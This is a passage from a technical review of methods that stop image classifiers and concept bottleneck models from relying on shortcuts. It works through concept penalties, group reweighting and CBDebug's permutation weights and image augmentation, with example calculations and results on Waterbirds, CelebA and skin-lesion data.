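Both methods were about as accurate as the ordinary network on biased images and lost almost no accuracy on clean ones. The third row shows that giving a network the concepts recovered much of the lost accuracy, and the penalty accounted for another 5.5 points. A mask would also fail against this kind of shortcut, because noise covers the whole photograph.

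The results depend on two assumptions. First, the shortcut must not affect the scores for the known concepts. Wang and colleagues arranged this by training the concept encoder on images with the same level of noise throughout. In an ordinary dataset, a "beak" score may already contain information about the water, and the penalty would then encourage the model to rely on that information. When they trained the encoder on biased images instead, both methods still did better than the alternatives unless the bias was complete. Second, the list of known concepts must not include the shortcut itself. If the list contained "lake", the penalty would treat the shortcut as a trusted concept.

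The second assumption, that the shortcut adds no information about the label once the known concepts are available, also matters for choosing λ. Wang and colleagues choose the largest λ that does not make accuracy on biased validation data significantly worse than an ordinary network's. If the background helps to classify half-hidden birds, ignoring it lowers accuracy on the biased data, so this rule will result in a weak penalty.

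A test on detecting fluid in the lungs from chest X-rays did not satisfy this assumption. The researchers removed images until men were much more likely than women to have the condition. The known concepts were the 2,048 internal values of a network trained to recognise an enlarged heart, a related condition, so they were not human-readable. The EYE penalty gave the best results overall, but every model got worse when the researchers reversed the link between sex and disease in the test set. The penalty's advantage over the CBM was clearest when the test set resembled the biased training set, where relying on a shortcut does the least harm.

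### Penalizing reliance on an internal direction

Fel and colleagues, at the company Goodfire, also penalize the use of a specific undesired concept, but they measure that use inside the network. They first estimate the direction in the network's internal values along which the concept varies. The penalty is λ times the average of ν², where ν measures how strongly the score for a label responds to a change along that direction. In the simplest version, ν is the gradient of the score along the direction. This version resembles the penalty of Ross and colleagues, but it uses the same direction for every image, so nobody has to draw masks.

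Such a penalty can remove indirect reliance that deletion leaves behind. In the invented bird model, a change of background still moves the total by 0.8 after "beach" is deleted. A penalty on the whole direction can reduce this to zero, for instance by changing the weight on "beach" from 1 to −0.8:

| Image | Total, "beach" deleted | Total, weight of −0.8 on "beach" |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 2.0 | 1.2 |
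| Waterbird on land | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Landbird on water | 0.8 | 0 |
| Landbird on land | 0 | 0 |

The negative weight on "beach" cancels the effect of water on the "beak" score, which the model can do only because it still has a "beach" score. Someone reading the weights might misinterpret this model, since it appears to treat a beach as evidence against a waterbird.

Fel and colleagues tested their penalties on ordinary image networks, not on concept-based models. In their version of Waterbirds, which had 2,066 training images, the background predicted the label perfectly, so the labels alone did not favor using the bird over the background. To supply the missing information, the researchers estimated the background's direction in the network's internal values from 64 other birds shown on both backgrounds. They updated this estimate every 100 training steps because those values change as the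 network learns.

Worst-group accuracy rose from 51.6% to between 93% and 97.7%, depending on the method used to compute ν. The choice of direction mattered more. In a network with a frozen encoder, using the average difference between the two backgrounds gave a worst-group accuracy of about 90%, while using the direction a probe learned for detecting the background gave about 80%. A probe learns the direction that separates the two backgrounds most reliably, which may differ from how the internal values change when the background changes. Whichever direction researchers use, penalizing reliance on a concept does not guarantee that the network stops encoding it.

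Pairs of images that differ only in background are easy to make for Waterbirds, because researchers paste the birds onto the backgrounds, but they are hard to make for most real data. A second experiment used chest X-rays without such pairs. The label was a collapsed lung, and the shortcut was the chest drain that doctors use to treat it. In the 1,152 training images, every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain and no other patient did. The researchers estimated the direction of "drain" from another 600 images, with equal numbers for each combination of disease and drain.

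Ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 33.3%, compared with 56.0% for training on balanced data. The penalties closed most of this gap, but so did simpler methods that delete the direction from the internal values. The penalties therefore had no clear advantage in this setup, which used a frozen encoder and a linear final layer.

Fel and colleagues then replaced the drain labels with ratings from a language model. They broke the network's internal values into 12,288 features, kept the 120 that best separated patients with and without a collapsed lung, and had the language model rate how likely each was to be spurious. The features with high scores showed tubes, electrode leads, text and the edges of images. The researchers used these features to sort the 600 images by how strongly they showed the suspected shortcuts, and estimated several directions from the differences. Penalizing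 these directions matched or exceeded balanced training in several cases.

That is a promising way to find a shortcut nobody has named, but the evidence is limited. Each group in the test set had only 25 patients, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points. The target of 56.0% is also not much better than guessing between two labels. The language model did not receive the drain labels, but the researchers used them to balance the 600 images and to choose the settings that gave the best worst-group accuracy on validation data, which a hospital unaware of the drains could not have done.

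## Turning feedback on concepts into sample weights and altered images

A penalty discourages a model from using a shortcut, but the shortcut still predicts the label in the training data. Another approach is to change the data so that the shortcut predicts the label less well. CBDebug (Concept Bottleneck Debugger; Enouen and Galhotra, 2026) uses the concepts that a person has rejected to weight every training image and alter some of them, then retrains the model. In tests with users, it raised worst-group accuracy more than ordinary retraining did for both PIP-Net and Post-hoc CBM.

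### Rebalancing with group labels

CBDebug builds on methods for ordinary networks, most of which need someone to label the shortcut. One of them is group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds when they introduced that dataset. Instead of the average loss over all images, group DRO minimises the average loss of the group where that loss is highest:

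max over groups of (average loss in the group)

During training, each group has a share of the total weight. The method repeatedly multiplies each group's share by exp(step size × the group's loss), then rescales the shares to add up to 1. Suppose the four groups of Waterbirds start with 25% each, the step size is 0.1, and the loss is 1.2 for waterbirds on land and 0.2 for the other groups. If the losses stayed the same, waterbirds on land would have 27% of the weight after one round of updates and 71% after twenty. In practice, their loss falls as the network learns from them, and the weight shifts towards whichever group then has the highest loss.

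A simpler method gives each group a fixed weight inversely proportional to its size. Sagawa and colleagues prove that when the loss is convex, as it is for a linear layer with fixed inputs, the group DRO solution minimizes the weighted loss for some set of fixed group weights. For a deep network, such weights may not exist.

Both methods have little effect once a network has memorised every training image, because the loss is then close to zero in all groups and stays small even when multiplied by a large weight. Sagawa and colleagues therefore had to stop training early or penalise large network weights much more strongly than usual.

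Group DRO needs a group label for every training image, but last-layer retraining, which Kirichenko and colleagues proposed, needs far fewer labels. Their networks had learned the features of the birds as well as the background, so the method keeps the encoder and trains a new final layer on a small held-out set with equal numbers of images from every group. To build this set, they keep all the held-out images from the smallest group and draw the same number at random from each of the others. They train a layer on each of ten such sets and average the layers.

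Held-out images worked better than images the encoder had already trained on. Kirichenko and colleagues also mention a later variant that gives more weight to held-out images with a high loss, so it needs no balanced set. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* reports that a model can remain susceptible to shortcuts after its last layer is retrained.

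### From rejected concepts to shortcut labels

Once a user has rejected "lake" and "forest", CBDebug can use the encoder's scores for those two concepts as estimated shortcut labels, so people don't need to label individual images. For Waterbirds, the scores form a table with one row for each of the 4,795 training images and one column for each rejected concept.

Group DRO needs discrete groups, but the scores are continuous and would have to be divided first. If a user rejected 20 concepts, splitting each score into high and low would create about two million combinations of scores and labels, with no examples in nearly all of them. Enouen and Galhotra therefore chose permutation weighting, which works directly with continuous scores.

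*Permutation Weighting* (Arbour, Dimmery and Sondhi, 2019) introduced this technique for estimating the effect of a treatment that was not assigned at random. If older patients receive a drug more often, for example, a difference in outcomes may be due to their age. Suitable weights make treatment independent of age, as a randomised trial would. CBDebug uses the label as the treatment and the scores of the rejected concepts as the pat ​ients' characteristics.

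*Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (Makar, Packer and colleagues, 2021) had already used such weights against a single yes-or-no shortcut. *Causally motivated multi-shortcut identification & removal* (Zheng and Makar, 2022) used permutation weighting to extend the method to any number of shortcuts of any type. Both methods require shortcut labels for every training image, such as the type of camera or the patient's sex. CBDebug replaces those labels with concept scores.

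### How shuffling the labels produces the weights

The calculation has four steps:

1. Pair each image's label, y, with its scores for the rejected concepts, v.
2. Copy these pairs and shuffle the labels among the images, which breaks any link between y and v.
3. Train a classifier, η, to estimate the probability that a pair comes from the shuffled copy. It receives only y and v, not the image.
4. Give each training image the weight u = η/(1 − η).

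In the real data, a combination of label and scores has probability P(y, v). In the shuffled copy, its probability is P(y)P(v), because shuffling makes the two independent without changing how common each label or score is. Since both sets are the same size, an ideal classifier gives

η = P(y)P(v) / [P(y)P(v) + P(y, v)]

Dividing this by 1 − η cancels the denominator:

u = η/(1 − η) = P(y)P(v) / P(y, v)

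Each combination's share of the total weight is then

P(y, v) × u = P(y)P(v)

which is the definition of independence. In the weighted data, a model can no longer predict the label from the rejected concepts' scores any better than by guessing from how common each label is.

The formula fails if a combination of y and v is missing from the real data, because P(y, v) is then zero. Zheng and Makar point out that, without more data or strong assumptions, no method that learns from the data can generalise to such a combination. Weights therefore could not have helped with the version of Waterbirds in which every waterbird was on water.

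The classifier's probabilities also have to be accurate, especially near 1. An image with η = 0.94 has a weight of about 16, but one with η = 0.88 has a weight of about 7. Arbour and colleagues therefore assume a training loss whose minimum gives correct probabilities, such as the logistic loss. Because each shuffle is one random sample of the independent data, they average the weights over several shuffles. Enouen and Galhotra used five shuffles. They also divided the images into five parts and computed each part's weights with a classifier trained on the other four.

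### The weights on Waterbirds

If the true background of every image is known, the ideal weights can be calculated from the group sizes. The training set has 1,113 waterbirds, and 3,554 of its 4,795 images show land. If bird and background were independent, there would be 1,113 × 3,554 / 4,795, or about 825, waterbirds on land. There are actually 56, so each gets a weight of 825/56, or about 14.7. The last column shows the average weights that Enouen and Galhotra report from the feedback of one randomly chosen user.

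| Group | Training images | Number if independent | Ideal weight | CBDebug's average weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 2,729 | 0.78 | 1.1 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 953 | 5.2 | 2.9 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 825 | 14.7 | 7.1 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 288 | 0.27 | 0.6 |

CBDebug's weights favour the right groups but are less extreme than the ideal ones. Multiplying CBDebug's weights by the group sizes shows how much of the correlation remains. Landbirds on water count as 184 × 2.9, or 534 images, and landbirds on land count as 3,848, so images with water backgrounds make up 12% of the landbirds' total sample weight.

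| Weights | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on water | Accuracy of the background rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 95% | 95% |
| CBDebug | 12% | 61% | 83% |
| Ideal | 26% | 26% | 63% |

The difference between the two kinds of bird shrinks from 90 percentage points to 49. The background rule, "water means waterbird, land means landbird", becomes less accurate but is still slightly more accurate than calling every bird a landbird, which would be correct for 81% of the total weight. With the ideal weights, calling every bird a landbird would be correct for 77% of the total weight, and the background rule for only 63%.

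One likely reason the correlation remains is that the weights balance the label against the concept scores, which measure the background imperfectly. Suppose a score detects whether the background is water or land and is right for 95% of the images in every group. Even a perfect classifier η would then give average weights of 0.9, 2.9, 7.2 and 0.7, in the order of the table, which are close to the weights Enouen and Galhotra report.

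A small error rate has such a large effect because the common groups are much bigger than the rare ones. The score would correctly classify about 53 of the 56 waterbirds on land as being on land. But it would also misclassify 5% of the 1,057 waterbirds on water, about 53 images, as being on land. About half of the waterbirds with high weights would therefore be on water.

Errors in η probably contribute too. The average weight for waterbirds on land was 5.5 when Enouen and Galhotra divided the data into two parts, so that each classifier learned from only half of the images, and 8.3 when they divided it into ten. Increasing the number of shuffles from one to ten lowered the average weight slightly, from 7.7 to 6.6.

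Rejecting many concepts may also make the weights less stable, a problem Zheng and Makar warn of when weights depend on many shortcut labels. Their method therefore first runs statistical tests to find the labels that affect the image and are related to the class. It also adds a penalty that makes the network's internal representation independent of the shortcuts, because weighting alone makes the trained model vary more from one sample of data to another. CBDebug has neither the tests nor the penalty, and relies on the user to choose the relevant concepts.

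More accurate weights would make training harder in another way. With the ideal weights, the 56 waterbirds on land would have 17% of the total weight and 74% of the weight of all waterbirds. PIP-Net trains on batches of 64 images, and about half of those batches would contain none of the 56. Another batch might contain two, each counting as much as 54 waterbirds on water. Enouen and Galhotra say they also alter the images because of this kind of instability.

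### Altering the images

An image with a low weight usually agrees with the shortcut, such as a waterbird on water. CBDebug alters these images most often. The probability of altering an image with weight u is

p = [(u_max − u) / (u_max − u_min)]^γ

where u_max and u_min are the largest and smallest weights in the training set. The exponent γ controls how quickly the probability falls as the weight rises. If the four average weights were the only weights in the data, the probabilities would be:

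| Group | Weight | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | 0.6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Landbirds on land | 1.1 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Landbirds on water | 2.9 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| Waterbirds on land | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Real weights vary within each group, and a single extreme weight changes all the probabilities. If one image had a weight of 30, a waterbird on land with a weight of 7.1 would have a 61% chance of alteration even with γ = 2. Enouen and Galhotra introduced γ because the probabilities were extremely skewed without it. They used γ = 2 for most datasets and 5 for the skin lesions in ISIC, where computer-generated concept images look different from the medical photographs. As γ increases, CBDebug alters fewer images and eventually relies almost entirely on the weighting.

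For PIP-Net, CBDebug alters images using a method based on CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another. It picks five rejected prototypes at random and, for each, pastes in one of the ten training patches that activate that prototype most. A photo of a gull over the sea might then have five small patches of bamboo and water scattered across it.

This suits PIP-Net because a prototype's score for an image is its highest value in any cell, so a single patch of bamboo can raise the bamboo score about as much as a whole background of it. If half of the rejected prototypes show land and half show water, five random patches will include at least one of land about 97% of the time. Nearly all the altered waterbird images would then contain some land, and nearly all the altered landbird images some water, so neither would help much in predicting the label. But the patches may cover part of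 the bird, and their sharp edges could help the encoder tell them from natural backgrounds.

Post-hoc CBM's concepts are words, so CBDebug has no image patches to paste. It instead uses Mixup, which blends two images pixel by pixel. CBDebug picks one rejected concept at random and combines 75% of the training image with 25% of a picture of that concept. For example, a pixel with a brightness of 200 in a bird photograph and 40 in a picture of a forest would become 0.75 × 200 + 0.25 × 40 = 160.

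In their original forms, CutMix and Mixup also mix the labels, so a blend of 75% cat and 25% dog is labeled in those proportions. CBDebug leaves the label unchanged because the user has judged the added concept irrelevant to the task. A waterbird with some forest blended in is still a waterbird, and training on many such images teaches the model that forest is weak evidence for "landbird". If a user rejected a useful concept such as "webbed feet" by mistake, the weights would make webbed feet a worse predictor of "waterbird", and the altered images would show them on landbirds.

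### Where the concept images come from

*Discover and Cure* (Wu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) introduced the collection of concept pictures that CBDebug uses. The collection has 200 pictures for each of 224 concepts, generated with Stable Diffusion. The paper's method, DISC, is meant to find shortcuts without human help, on the assumption that a shortcut's link to the label varies between parts of the data.

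DISC first divides the images of each class into clusters, using the internal values and predictions of an ordinary network. It combines one cluster from each class into an "environment", such as cats and dogs photographed indoors. For each environment, it calculates how training on those images alone would change the network's final layer, and how much that change would strengthen the link between a concept and a class. A concept's sensitivity is the variance of this number across environments. For example, if "bed" scored 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for "cat" in three environments, its sensitivity would be about 0.11, but if it scored 0.5 in all three, its sensitivity would be zero.

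DISC then blends pictures of the most sensitive concepts into images of the other classes, without changing their labels. If "bed" is linked to cats, it blends beds into photographs of dogs. It recalculates the sensitivities in every pass through the data, because suppressing one shortcut can strengthen another. The concept collection does not have to contain the exact shortcut. For example, it has no pictures of rulers, a known shortcut in the skin-lesion images, but "stripes" was among the three most sensitive concepts on those images.

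CBDebug chooses pictures less precisely than DISC, which would blend only land concepts into waterbirds. CBDebug picks at random from all the concepts the user rejected, so if half of them were water scenes, half of the altered waterbirds on water would receive more water. This hardly matters with five patches per image, but Post-hoc CBM gets only one picture per image. This may be one reason why augmentation without weights did almost nothing for Post-hoc CBM on Waterbirds in the tests with users.

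The methods also differ in what they need to know about the shortcut:

| Method | Information about the shortcut | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Group label for every training image | Weights of groups during training |
| Last-layer retraining | Group labels for a small held-out set | Final layer only |
| Zheng and Makar | Possible shortcut labels for every training image | Weights of images, plus a penalty |
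| DISC | None, except on Waterbirds | Images |
| CBDebug | List of rejected concepts | Weights of images, and images |

On Waterbirds, Wu and colleagues gave extra weight to the rare groups to make their results more stable, and this weighting requires group labels. CBDebug computes its weights without group labels, but it can only act on a shortcut that the user recognises among the model's concepts.

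### Retraining with a frozen encoder

After computing the weights and altering the images, CBDebug retrains the edited model, multiplying each image's classification error by its weight. With PIP-Net, retraining includes the encoder, at a fiftieth of its original learning rate, so it can change what the prototypes respond to as well as how much each one counts. In the invented bird model, it could reduce water's share of the "beak" score. But a network as large as PIP-Net can also memorise the rare images, in which case their weights have little effect.

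Post-hoc CBM freezes the encoder, so the weights can only change how much the inference layer uses each concept, but this can still help. Suppose a score for wing shape identifies 85% of the birds correctly in every group, and a score for "water" follows the background exactly. On the unweighted images, "water" predicts better, with 95% accuracy. CBDebug's weights reduce the accuracy of "water" to 83%, and the ideal weights reduce it to 63%, while wing shape stays at 85%.

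The weights can therefore also discourage substitutes that nobody rejected, such as the "water" concept that appeared after ordinary retraining. If the scores for "lake" and "harbor" indicate which images contain water, weights that balance those scores also make "water" a worse predictor. With CBDebug's actual weights, the background still provides some information beyond wing shape, so the layer would probably keep using the background to some extent.

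Memorisation is less of a problem here, because the layer uses few concepts and has little capacity to fit 56 individual photographs.

Altered images also work differently when the encoder is frozen. CLIP scores each blended image, and the inference layer trains on the new scores. If blending a lake into a photograph of a landbird raises the photograph's "beak" score, "beak" becomes a less reliable sign of a waterbird, and training shifts weight to concepts whose scores change less. If water changes the scores of every useful concept on the list, the layer can only offset these changes against each other, for instance by giving a negative weight to a scene word that the user did not reject.

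## When reweighting and augmentation work, and when they fail

### The tests with users

Enouen and Galhotra tested CBDebug on PIP-Net and Post-hoc CBM with two datasets, Waterbirds and MetaShift. They trained each model three times per dataset, from different random starts. Two of the six students from the debugging sessions marked the undesired concepts in each trained model, and the researchers retrained the model separately on each student's answers. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation over the three starts for the original models and over the six sessions for the rest.

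| Model and dataset | Original | Reweighting only | Augmentation only | CBDebug (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net, Waterbirds | 71.9 ± 2.7 | 74.2 ± 4.8 | 75.5 ± 2.9 | 79.4 ± 4.3 |
| PIP-Net, MetaShift | 52.4 ± 2.0 | 56.1 ± 1.3 | 55.6 ± 3.3 | 57.3 ± 3.1 |
| Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | 25.8 ± 3.0 | 55.6 ± 15.2 | 25.9 ± 11.4 | 51.9 ± 16.2 |
| Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift | 84.5 ± 2.2 | 87.3 ± 1.8 | 86.3 ± 4.5 | 89.3 ± 1.3 |

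CBDebug raised both worst-group and average accuracy in all four cases, and it beat ordinary retraining each time by 4.0 to 18.7 points. These gains are larger than chance would usually produce. For PIP-Net on Waterbirds, the gain is 7.5 points, with a standard error of about 2.4. This standard error assumes that the six sessions were independent, but each pair of students edited the same trained model.

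The spread matters most for Post-hoc CBM on Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy averaged 52%, with a standard deviation of 16 points, so some students' feedback probably left the model wrong on most of its worst group. Even the average is only about as good as random guessing, but it is still a real improvement on the original model, which was wrong on three quarters of its worst group.

### Reweighting and augmentation separately

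For PIP-Net, neither reweighting nor augmentation alone clearly improved on deleting the rejected prototypes without retraining, which gave 74.4% on Waterbirds and 55.0% on MetaShift. Using both gained 7.5 points on Waterbirds, compared with 2.3 and 3.6 separately, though differences of this size are within the variation between sessions.

For Post-hoc CBM on Waterbirds, all of the improvement came from reweighting. Augmentation alone left worst-group accuracy unchanged, and adding it to reweighting lowered average accuracy from 80.0% to 73.6%. Enouen and Galhotra also varied γ, the exponent that determines how many images CBDebug alters. Raising γ from 1 to 10, which reduced the number of altered images, increased average accuracy slightly, from 75.3% to 77.8%, while worst-group accuracy stayed between 58% and 63%. These figures come from runs in which a language model gave the feedback.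 On MetaShift, the combination did about two points better than reweighting alone, so the blended images may have helped.

The concepts the retrained models used are a second source of evidence. In Enouen and Galhotra's Waterbirds example, Post-hoc CBM's five most important concepts for "waterbird" no longer included any scene words. They were "duck-like body", "hooked seabird beak", "orange wings", "orange eyes" and "orange nape". The first two make sense, but few waterbirds are orange, so CLIP's scores for the other three may reflect something else in the photographs. On MetaShift, both "long whiskers" and "short whiskers" counted as evidence for "cat", which suggests that the scores depend more on whiskers, or on cats, than on length.

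For PIP-Net on Waterbirds, prototypes showing parts of birds replaced the two bamboo prototypes among the six most active. The researchers did not test the retrained models on images with swapped backgrounds, so we do not know how much the new prototypes and concepts still depend on the background.

### The costs on CelebA and ISIC

To test Post-hoc CBM on more datasets, Enouen and Galhotra replaced the students with the language model GPT-3.5-turbo. The results for CelebA and the skin lesions in ISIC come only from this automated feedback. The measure for ISIC is AUROC, the percentage of pairs of one malignant and one benign image in which the model scores the malignant image higher, and random guessing would give 50%.

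| Dataset and measure | Original | Reweighting only | Augmentation only | CBDebug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst group | 25.8 ± 3.0 | 61.9 ± 15.8 | 32.9 ± 6.7 | 58.3 ± 6.0 |
| MetaShift, worst group | 84.5 ± 2.2 | 84.1 ± 5.2 | 84.4 ± 4.8 | 87.5 ± 2.8 |
| CelebA, worst group | 8.7 ± 0.9 | 53.3 ± 5.3 | 38.9 ± 12.6 | 51.3 ± 3.9 |
| CelebA, average | 76.2 ± 0.8 | 73.9 ± 5.4 | 71.5 ± 6.2 | 68.7 ± 4.1 |
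| ISIC, AUROC | 39.3 ± 3.7 | 52.6 ± 5.2 | 18.6 ± 8.1 | 58.0 ± 11.6 |

On CelebA, CBDebug raised worst-group accuracy by 42.6 points but lowered average accuracy by 7.5. Blond men, presumably the worst group at the start, make up less than 1% of the training photographs. If the test photographs have similar proportions, the gain on blond men added about 0.4 points to the average, so accuracy on everyone else fell by about eight points. Reweighting alone was the better choice here, since it did about as well on the worst group and lowered average accuracy by only 2.3 points.

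Both the original and the retrained model were also weak classifiers. Labeling everyone dark-haired would be right for about 85% of the training photographs, more than either model's average accuracy. One likely cause is the list of concepts. The 16 phrases the researchers added for this task include "light color" and "less visible roots" but not "blond hair", and reweighting can only move the inference layer's weights to concepts on the list. After CBDebug, the main evidence for dark hair was "dark color", "granite", "mirror", "eyebrow" and "house".

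On ISIC, the original model's AUROC of 39.3 means that it ranked lesions the wrong way round more often than not. The researchers used test sets built to expose reliance on artefacts, on which a model with that reliance can easily score below chance. With augmentation alone, the AUROC fell to 18.6, so in about 81% of pairs of one benign and one malignant lesion, the model rated the benign one as more likely to be malignant. Losing useful signal would have moved the score towards 50, so the model had evidently learned a strong cue that was misleading on the test images.

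The full method, which altered fewer of the ISIC images, reached 58.0, but this is not clearly better than chance, given a standard deviation of 11.6 over three runs.

### Methods that guess the groups

Some methods try to find the rare groups without anyone labeling them. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a network, collects the training images it misclassifies, and trains again with extra weight on those images. Learning from Failure (LfF) trains two networks together. It trains one to rely on the easiest cue and the other with more weight on images that are hard for the first. Both methods assume that the images that are hard for a network are the ones that contradict the shortcut.

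Enouen and Galhotra tried JTT and LfF on PIP-Net. JTT had little effect, with a worst-group accuracy of 71.7% on Waterbirds and 51.9% on MetaShift. LfF reached 75.4% and 56.0%. CBDebug beat LfF by 4.0 points on Waterbirds and 1.3 on MetaShift, though the MetaShift difference could easily be due to chance. Reweighting from the students' feedback, without augmentation, did no better than LfF. Human feedback therefore improved worst-group accuracy slightly over LfF. It also lets an expert choose what to remove, which LfF does not.

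JTT usually does much better than this. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) lists it at 86.7% on Waterbirds with an ordinary network. Part of the difference may come from how the settings were chosen. Enouen and Galhotra used average accuracy on validation images, because choosing by worst-group accuracy requires group labels. That is fair for a method presented as not needing them, but choosing by average accuracy can favour settings that leave the shortcut in place.

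### Methods that know the groups

The same 2026 comparison lists five methods that use group labels, including group DRO and CPT, and introduces D2CP, which does not use them. The table compares the worst-group accuracy of group DRO, CPT, D2CP and CBDebug. Most of the figures for ordinary networks come from the papers that introduced each method, so the networks differ, and the versions of MetaShift differ too.

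| Method | Group labels in training? | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO, ordinary network | Yes | 86.5% | 88.3% | 80.3% |
| CPT, ordinary network | Yes | 93.5% | 92.0% | 83.2% |
| D2CP, ordinary network | No | 90.8% | 91.8% | 82.2% |
| CBDebug, PIP-Net | No | 79.4% | Not tested | 57.3% |
| CBDebug, Post-hoc CBM | No | 51.9% | 51.3% | 89.3% |

Like CBDebug, D2CP turns concepts into estimated shortcut labels for each image. It finds the concepts automatically with an image-generating model. On CelebA's training images, the estimated labels were right for 80% to 99% of the images in three groups but only 50.3% in the fourth, which by the dataset's usual coding is blond men. Training with these labels, without the method's other parts, still raised worst-group accuracy from 67.4% to 84.4%. Errors in the shortcut labels are therefore unlikely to be the only reason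 for CBDebug's low figure on CelebA.

The choice of classifier probably matters more. *CHOQOLATE* (2026) introduces a CBM that combines CLIP's concept scores using only non-negative weights, and compares it with methods that receive group labels. Of those methods, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of only 67.3% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA, and last-layer retraining reached 53.2% and 37.9%. CBDebug's 51.3% on CelebA is higher than both methods' results on that dataset.

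The Waterbirds results are less favorable to CBDebug. With ordinary training and the scene concepts still in place, the CBM in *CHOQOLATE* had a worst-group accuracy of 46.5% and an average accuracy of 84.6%. Post-hoc CBM after CBDebug had 51.9% and 73.6%. Much of CBDebug's 26-point gain may have come from starting with an unusually weak model.

A simpler alternative is to remove every scene word from the list before training. In *CHOQOLATE* this raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 60.3%. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) reports that retraining a linear CBM with only bird-related concepts raised accuracy on the two worst groups by about 13 points each. When Enouen and Galhotra tested ordinary retraining, they removed only the concepts that users had rejected, and the model then relied on other scene words. They did not test retraining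 on a list with no scene words, so it is unclear how much reweighting would help once all of them are removed.

### How good the feedback was

Students reviewing the same model agreed on most prototypes but on only about half of the text concepts. Enouen and Galhotra do not explain how they calculated agreement. If it is the share of all concepts on which two students gave the same answer, students who decided by coin toss would agree on about 50%. If it is the share of concepts rejected by either student that both rejected, the students agreed more than the figures suggest. Two students who each rejected ten concepts, seven of them in common, would agree on 7 out of 13, or 54%.

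The instructions may explain some of the disagreement. For PIP-Net, students had to mark prototypes that did not focus on the right object, which they could check by looking. For Post-hoc CBM, they had to mark concepts that seemed "irrelevant or non-causal for the prediction", and reasonable people can disagree about whether a concept like "olive crown" is relevant to being a landbird.

Disagreement over which text concepts to reject does limited harm, because CBDebug does not require users to reject every scene word. If one student rejects "lake" and another rejects "harbor", the scores for both concepts separate water backgrounds from land, so the resulting weights are similar.

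The students also had more help than a user normally would. The instructions explained shortcut learning with the example of wolves photographed in snow, and told the students that some concepts had been deliberately added to the text list as candidates for removal. A doctor checking a new model would not know whether it relied on any undesired concepts.

GPT-3.5-turbo rejected more concepts on average than the students did. On Waterbirds, CBDebug reached 58.3% with GPT-3.5-turbo's feedback and 51.9% with the students'. On MetaShift, it reached 87.5% with GPT-3.5-turbo's feedback and 89.3% with the students'. Neither difference is clearly more than chance. However, much of the basis for GPT-3.5-turbo's choices came from the prompt, which defined a spurious concept as one that is not a physical attribute of the object and may correlate with the label through dataset bias, and gave "background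 scenery or co-occurring objects" as examples. Background scenery is the known shortcut in Waterbirds, so GPT-3.5-turbo was applying a rule that already described the answer. It also judged only the concepts' wording, not what affects CLIP's scores for them.

### When the feedback is wrong

Enouen and Galhotra warn that inaccurate or adversarial feedback can undermine the gains, but they did not measure how much. The formula for the weights suggests that the damage could be serious.

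Suppose that a "seabird beak" score is high for 95% of waterbirds and 5% of landbirds. Dividing the Waterbirds training set by bird type and beak score then gives the same four counts as dividing it by bird type and background. If a user rejects the beak by mistake, the ideal weights are therefore the same as for rejecting the background. The 56 waterbirds with a low beak score get a weight of 14.7 each, and the other 1,057 waterbirds get 0.27 each.

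Training would then concentrate on waterbirds whose beaks are hidden or misread. If those birds appear on the usual backgrounds, water still predicts "waterbird" with 95% accuracy in the weighted data, but the beak no longer helps predict the label. The model would then rely on the background more than before. The calculation treats every rejected concept alike, so avoiding this outcome depends on the user's judgement about which concepts to reject.

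Enouen and Galhotra report no test with randomly rejected concepts, which would show how much of CBDebug's gain depends on that judgement. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) includes a similar control for a different retraining method, in which a "teacher", either a person or a program, decides which artificially altered images to add to the training data. One version of the teacher accepts or discards images at random. If it improved the model as much as the others, the improvement would come from the extra images and not from the feedback.

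Feedback on a concept can also be right for some classes and wrong for others, but CBDebug allows only one answer per concept. For example, a dataset might have 100 photographs each of the classes "winter", "dog" and "wolf", with snow in 95 of the winter scenes, 90 of the wolves and 10 of the dogs. Snow appears in 65% of all images, so the weights have to make it appear in 65% of each class. The five winter scenes without snow would each get a weight of 35/5, or 7, and the 95 with snow would each get 65/95, or 0.68. This stops the model from using snow to tell wolves from dogs, as intended, but it also makes snow useless as evidence for "winter".

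### Shortcuts that nobody can mark

CBDebug needs a concept that represents the shortcut and a user who recognises it. The ISIC test only partly met this condition. Known artefacts in the dataset include rulers, hair and gel bubbles, but the researchers used only textures, such as "stripes" and "bubbly", from the general collection of concepts. They added eight medical signs, such as "blue-white veil". Users could not reject "ruler" because it was not on the list. The "stripes" scores might rise when a ruler is in view, but they would also respond to other patterns on the skin.

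Reviewers would also keep prototypes that show parts of birds but partly detect JPEG compression, like those in the experiment by Hoffmann and colleagues. CBDebug would then have no score for compression, so it could not balance compression against the label. Methods that start from the model's errors, such as LfF, could still counter the shortcut if the training data contain enough images that contradict it.

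### Groups that are rare or missing

Reweighting gets less reliable as the rare groups shrink. A standard way to measure this is the effective sample size,

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

which is the number of equally weighted images that would give an average of about the same precision. With the ideal weights for Waterbirds, the 1,113 waterbirds have an effective sample size of about 101. If only five of them were on land, each of the five would have a weight of about 163, and the effective sample size would be nine. Any peculiarity of those five photographs, such as a common pose, could become a new shortcut.

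If every waterbird is on water and every landbird is on land, the formula gives each waterbird a weight of 0.23 and each landbird a weight of 0.77. These weights change the balance between the classes but not the link between bird type and background.

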